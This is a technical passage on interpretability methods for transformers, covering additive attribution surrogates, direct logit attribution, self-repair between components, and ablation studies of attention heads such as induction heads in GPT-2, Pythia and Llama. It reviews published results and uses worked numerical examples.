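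A perfect rank correlation is possible even when a large share of the variance comes from interactions. Suppose each of ten sentences doubles the probability of an answer. A surrogate that counts the visible sentences ranks every mask correctly, so its rank correlation is 1, but the best additive fit to the probabilities has an R² of only 0.59. The logarithm of the probability is exactly additive in this example. A high rank correlation may therefore mean that the effects would add up on some other scale, but it doesn't show that they add up on the scale in use.

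A good ranking is enough for many purposes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to remove less important passages from HotpotQA documents before asking the model to answer again. This improved the answers more than using a surrogate fitted to each text with 32 masks. Suppose a model gives the correct answer only when two particular passages are both visible. Under random half-masking, an additive surrogate for that model has an R² of 0.67 because it misses the interaction. But it gives those two passages equal scores and all the others zero, so the top two are the right ones to keep.

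Interactions can still improve the selection. Butler and colleagues looked for the group of words or sentences whose removal would change the output most. Removing the groups selected with ProxySPEX changed it over 20 per cent more than removing those selected with the LASSO. Redundancy may be one reason. If two sentences state the same fact, removing only one may change nothing, so a surrogate needs an interaction term to predict that removing both will have a large effect.

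## Removing and tracing components inside transformers

A transformer's components look better suited to an additive description than its tokens do, because attention heads and MLP layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Linear models predict fairly well what happens when researchers slightly damage many random components, but can fail badly when they remove a few components that do the same job.

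### The sum behind the score

Take a model that chooses between two answers, and let c_k be the vector that component k adds at the position where the answer comes next. The token's own starting vector counts as a component too. The final layer normalisation centres the total, divides it by σ, the standard deviation of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Everything except the division is linear, so the log odds between the two answers are

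score = constant + (c₁·d + c₂·d + … + c_n·d) / σ

Here d is a fixed vector that combines the learned weights with the difference between the two answers' output vectors. If you hold σ at its actual value, component k directly contributes c_k·d/σ, and these direct contributions add up exactly to the score. This calculation is called direct logit attribution. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces it to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist.

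The sum is exact for every prompt, so its exactness isn't evidence that the components work independently. The sum also doesn't predict what happens when you remove a component, partly because σ depends on all of them. Suppose two components supply 4 and 2 before the division and σ is 2, so their direct contributions are 2 and 1. If removing the first lowers σ to 1, the remaining score is 2 rather than 1.

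Later components also use the outputs of earlier ones as input. Researchers have studied this in GPT-2 with sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Alice". Heads called name movers copy a name to the output, and S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to the repeated name. An S-inhibition head could contribute nothing directly to the output, yet removing it could shift the name movers' attention to "Bob" and change the answer.

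### When one component covers for another

Suppose the score is min(3, 3A + 3B), where A and B are 1 if a component is present and 0 if you remove it. Removing either component alone leaves the score at 3, but removing both lowers it to 0. The four-point test gives 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3, so the components interact.

One way to build this model is to have A write 3 and B, in a later layer, write 3 only if A hasn't. The direct contributions are then 3 for A and 0 for B. The table compares three additive accounts with the actual losses.

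| Account | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Direct contributions | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum of single removals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best additive fit, all four cases weighted equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Researchers call it self-repair when a later component makes up for a missing one. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named it the hydra effect in 2023. The same scores could also come from two components that always write 3 each and a later step that caps the total. To tell these cases apart, you would have to record B's output before and after removing A.

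### Slight damage to many components

*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) applies the random-masking test from the previous section to components instead of words. For each input, its method, COAR (component attribution via regression), repeatedly sets a random few per cent of the components to zero and fits a linear model with one coefficient per component. The linear model predicts the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer.

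They report the correlation between predicted and actual margins on new random subsets, averaged over inputs. The last column shows the square of this correlation, which is roughly the R² of the predictions after the best shift and rescaling.

| Network | Components | Share removed | Runs per input | Correlation | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
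| ResNet-50 (images) | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 (short stories) | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 200,000 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Phi-2 (yes-or-no questions) | 55,552 blocks of 10 vectors | 2.5% | 100,000 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Interactions may not account for everything these linear models miss. The linear model for Phi-2 had fewer than two runs per coefficient, so its estimates must be noisy. If the models were fitted by ordinary least squares, a rough correction for noise raises the additive share to about 0.7 for Phi-2 and 0.8 for GPT-2. A penalised fit would need a smaller correction. For ResNet-18, with over 20 runs per coefficient, noise makes little difference, and interactions probably account for more than 40 per cent of the variance.

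The choice of output may also favour GPT-2, because its margin is averaged over all the tokens in a story, while Phi-2's comes from a single answer. Averaging can smooth out sharp interactions that affect only a few tokens.

The damage to GPT-2 was also slight, which is another reason for caution. Its components are single weight vectors, about 5,400 in each of its 12 layers, so removing 2.5 per cent takes about 134 from a typical layer. Many heads lose a few vectors, but almost none is removed entirely. Any smooth function is close to linear over small enough changes, so we would expect some of this additivity however the heads interact.

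The coefficients also depend on how many filters are removed. For ResNet-50, Shah and colleagues fitted one set of coefficients with 5 per cent of the filters removed and another with 10 per cent. The first set was better at predicting the effects of small removals, and the second was better for large ones. If the network were additive, one set would work for both.

Removing filters one at a time from the intact ResNet-50 gave much worse predictions, with a correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.65. COAR's coefficients average a filter's effect over many damaged versions of the network, which suits the test better. Shah and colleagues also used them to choose eight filters whose removal cut the network's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66 to 20 per cent while preserving its overall accuracy.

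### Keeping heads and removing them

Linear models can also work when most of the heads are blocked. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied ten models that answer questions about images. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph while blocking the flow of image information through a random 75 per cent of its heads, and repeated this 10,000 times per photograph. To block a head, they replaced its keys and values for the image with averages from other images, so the head could still process the text.

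A linear model with one coefficient per head predicted the score of the correct answer with an average R² between 0.77 and 0.92 on unseen combinations of heads. Blocking single heads had little effect. In 80 per cent of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models, no head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the score. Kim and colleagues suggest that self-repair may hide the effects of single heads. But blocking one head would also have little effect if hundreds of heads each added a little to the score, even without self-repair.

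Another of their measurements tests redundancy better. They scaled the score to be 0 with all heads blocked and 1 with none blocked. Then they counted how many of the top heads they had to keep to raise the score above 0.8, and how many they had to block to bring it below 0.2. In an additive model the two counts are equal, because if a set of heads contributes 0.8 alone, blocking it leaves 0.2. They had to block far more heads than they had to keep, and the gap was wider in larger models. The heads are therefore partly redundant, even though a linear model fits the heavily blocked network well.

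The redundant pair from above shows how both findings can be true. If you remove each component independently with probability q, the best additive fit to min(3, 3A + 3B) has an R² of 2q/(1 + q). If both components are instead necessary, with a score of 3AB, the R² is 2(1 − q)/(2 − q).

| Probability of removal | Either component is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.97 |
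| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.40 |

Removing more components can thus make a network look more or less additive, depending on how its components interact. With heavy removal, one member of a redundant pair is usually missing, so removing the other lowers the score. The additive fit then describes the damaged network rather than the intact one. At 75 per cent removal, it predicts a score of 4.7 with both components present, when the actual score is 3. It also predicts that removing one of them will lower the score by 2.25, when the score would actually stay the same.

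When few components are removed at a time, an additive model fits a redundant pair very badly, but hardly anyone would notice. If each component has a 5 per cent chance of being removed, both are missing in only one run in 400, and the pair adds about a twentieth as much variance as a single component with an effect of 3.

### Interactions among heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX, their tree-based search for interactions, on the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each experiment covered the 96 heads in three consecutive layers near the start, middle or end of the model's 32 layers. They drew 5,000 random subsets of these heads to keep. For each subset, they set the outputs of the other heads to zero, scaled up the kept heads in each layer to compensate, and measured the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history.

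They then used the fitted surrogates to choose which heads to keep. Keeping the heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy on the other 111 questions than keeping those chosen with an additive LASSO fit. This held for all three groups of layers and every number of heads they tried. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for a much larger share of the surrogate's variance in the deeper layers.

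The scaling can create interactions within a layer, because each head's output depends on how many others remain. But with 32 heads per layer and about half removed, the scaling factor varies by only about 18 per cent, so the interactions it creates should account for roughly 3 per cent of the variance. The effect is the same at every depth, so it can't explain the increase with depth.

The choice of output is a more serious concern, because effects that add in one output can appear to interact in another. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with log odds of 3, and two heads each contribute 2. Removing either head lowers the log odds to 1 and leaves the answer right, while removing both lowers them to −1 and makes the answer wrong. The effects are additive in log odds, but accuracy falls only when both heads are removed, as with the redundant pair.

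This could be important in the last layers. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so removing one can't change the output of another. Any interaction between them must arise in later components, in a normalisation step, or in the conversion of scores to right and wrong answers. Heads in layers 30 to 32 have few components after them. Repeating the experiment with log odds as the output would show how many of these interactions come from the conversion to right and wrong answers.

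### Removing the heads that copy

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) removed particular heads instead of random ones to study induction, a model's ability to copy a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, a model may predict "fox" after "red" because "red fox" appeared before. Wang gave the models 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy and measured how much better they predicted the second block than the first. To remove a head, Wang fixed its output at its average over many such texts.

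Wang chose the heads partly from the model's weights, using a coupling coefficient that measures how well the directions one head writes to match those another reads from. Grouping GPT-2's 144 heads by their strongest couplings gave a community of 30 that contained all five of the model's main induction heads and a previous-token head. The previous-token head gives each position information about the token before it, which induction heads use to find the right place to copy from.

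| Heads removed from GPT-2 | Number | Copying ability destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% |
| Rest of the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| Previous-token head and rest | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

Wang points out that the whole community's effect is larger than the sum of its parts. That is true of the parts in the first three rows, whose effects add up to 76.2 per cent. But if you split the same 30 heads into the five induction heads and the other 25, the effects add up to 133.7 per cent, which is more than the effect of the whole community.

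Both kinds of interaction seem to be present. Removing the previous-token head and the other 24 heads separately destroys a total of 15.4 per cent of the copying ability, but removing them together destroys 72.9 per cent, as if each could compensate for the loss of the other. The induction heads and the other 25 look more like two stages of one process, so damage to either stage stops most of the copying. If each stage passed on a fixed fraction of the ability, removing both would leave 0.392 × 0.271, or about 11 per cent, but it actually left 5 per cent.

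The previous-token head also shows that a strong connection between heads doesn't guarantee a large effect. Of all the heads that could feed the induction heads' keys, it had the highest coupling with every induction head, but GPT-2 copied nearly as well without it.

Removing the five main induction heads from each of six models destroyed very different shares of their copying ability: 3.6 per cent in GPT-2 large, 4.7 in GPT-2 medium, 41.3 in Pythia-2.8B, 60.0 in Pythia-160m, 60.8 in GPT-2 and 63.7 in GPT-Neo. The GPT-Neo figure is weak evidence about induction heads, because removing random sets of 32 heads from outside that model's community destroyed a median of 63.5 per cent. Model size doesn't explain the range, since Pythia-2.8B has more heads than GPT-2 large but depended far more on its top five.

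Removing the whole community destroyed at least 86 per cent of the ability in each of the six models. In GPT-2 medium and large, other heads in the community can evidently do most of the copying when the top five are removed. Wang attributes this to redundancy, including backup heads and self-repair, but did not measure whether other heads changed their outputs after the removal.

### What could explain the disagreement

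These experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Removed together | Choice | Replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues (GPT-2) | 1–5% of weight vectors | random | zero | margin averaged over a story |
| Kim and colleagues | image input to 75% of heads | random | average | score of the answer |
| Butler and colleagues | about half of 96 heads | random | zero, with the rest scaled up | accuracy |
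| Wang (GPT-2) | 1 to 30 of 144 heads | by function and wiring | average | copying ability |

The replacement value probably isn't the main cause, because linear models fitted reasonably well both when Shah and colleagues used zeros and when Kim and colleagues used averages. It may still change the size of the effects. Wang argues that zeroing a head exaggerates its importance, because doing so also removes a constant average output that later components rely on.

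The fraction of components removed affects additivity, though removing more doesn't always reduce it, as the redundant pair shows. Whether researchers pick the components at random probably matters more. If you remove each head with probability 5 per cent, all five induction heads are missing in about one run in three million. Even at 50 per cent, they are all missing in only one run in 32. A linear model fitted to random removals could therefore have a high R² and still be badly wrong about the effect of removing all five, which disables copying.

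The size of the components matters for a similar reason. Shah and colleagues damage GPT-2 only slightly, so backup heads rarely take over, but they do when Wang removes whole heads. Researchers could check this by fitting COAR to whole heads in GPT-2 and using it to predict the five rows of Wang's table. If the linear model predicted random removals well and these five badly, the choice of components would explain much of the disagreement.

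### Tracing with the attention pattern fixed

Another approach keeps the network intact and traces how information moved through it on one prompt. Anthropic researchers developed attribution graphs for this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each graph has a node for every active feature. These features are learned patterns that replace the network's neurons, usually with some error. Each edge shows how much one feature adds to the input of another.

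The edges add up because the method freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. With these fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the earlier components' outputs. The graph is therefore an exact sum for the frozen network, apart from the error of the learned features.

Freezing the attention pattern leaves out why the head attended where it did. Suppose a head gives "Alice" a weight of 0.9 and "Bob" a weight of 0.1, and their values are 2 and −2, so the head's output is 1.6. The frozen graph attributes 1.8 to "Alice" and −0.2 to "Bob", and nothing to an earlier component that directed the head's attention. If removing that component changes both weights to 0.5, the output falls to zero, but the graph predicts no change.

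The attention score itself is easier to break down. It is a product of a query and a key, and each of these is a sum over earlier components once the normalisation is fixed. If the query is a₁ + a₂ and the key is b₁ + b₂, the score is

a₁·b₁ + a₁·b₂ + a₂·b₁ + a₂·b₂

Each term in the attention score depends on both positions, so the score is a sum of pairwise interactions. Anthropic's 2025 work on tracing attention through feature interactions uses this structure to explain why a head attends to a token. The softmax then normalizes the scores across all tokens, so the attention weights can still contain much higher-order interactions.

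Chen and colleagues build a similar graph from a model's own heads and neurons, without learned features. They also freeze the attention weights and activations, but pass credit back to the components that produced them. At each head, they divide the credit equally among the queries, keys and values. This restores the S-inhibition heads to the graph, though the equal split is a convention, much like the Shapley value's equal division of an interaction.

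On 100 sentences of the "Alice and Bob" type, the graph recovered connections that earlier researchers had established by intervention. S-inhibition heads appeared as inputs to the name movers' queries in every case and were typically ranked first. As inputs to the keys, they appeared in 48 per cent of cases, with a median rank of 10.

Chen and colleagues also tested scores for how strongly each component affects later ones. They removed a component's vector from the input to all later attention layers, or all later MLP layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Across five Pythia models, the rank correlation within a layer between the scores and the drop in performance averaged 0.72 to 0.96. They chose about five components per layer with widely spread scores, which makes the components easier to rank. They also removed only one component at a time, so the test doesn't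 show whether the effects of several components add together.

A component can receive high credit in the graph without mattering for the task. Chen and colleagues compared the original sentences with similar ones in which no name repeats. In layers 2 to 6, the heads of the known circuit appeared in the relevant part of the graph 30 to 70 percentage points less often without the repetition. Components in the first layer received similarly high credit on both kinds of sentence, which suggests that they act like a constant in the sum.

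### Contributions and the effects of removal

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) write out the gap between contributions and removal effects. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 attention heads, prompts containing 200 Bs and Cs in different proportions. They measured how much the log odds between two answer words, such as "various" and "successful", changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. Neither answer was correct, so this "count effect" serves only as a controlled response to explain.

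For a set of heads, let F be the sum of the changes in their direct contributions between the two kinds of prompt, and let N be the part of the count effect that disappears when you set the heads' outputs to zero. Then

N = F − mismatch

The mismatch contains everything the sum leaves out, such as the responses of later components and changes in normalisation. Li and colleagues prove that if the mismatch is at most ε in size, F is within ε of N. This follows almost directly from the definition, and they stress that adding outputs in the residual stream doesn't guarantee a small ε. Their direct contributions also omit the division by σ, so the mismatch could be large even if no component responded to the removal.

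They therefore use contributions only to shortlist heads, and choose the final ones by intervention. One test removes the heads. The other replaces their outputs with averages from prompts with the other number of Bs, and checks whether this reproduces the count effect. They add one head at a time, testing each candidate together with the heads already chosen. A score of 1 is perfect on either test.

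| Order of symbols | Count effect | Heads chosen | Removal score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Cs first | 1.97 | 12 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Alternating | 1.66 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Random | 3.18 | about 7 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Random sets of the same size from the same layers had removal scores below 0.07, so the chosen heads matter. But the right set depends on the order of the symbols. The one head chosen for prompts with the Bs first had a replacement score of only 0.13 when the Cs came first.

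With eight heads for each order, testing heads jointly raised the average of the two scores by only 0.006 to 0.039 compared with a simpler ranking of individual heads. One number per head was therefore nearly enough to choose a good set here, even though the sum of the heads' direct contributions need not equal the effect of removing them.
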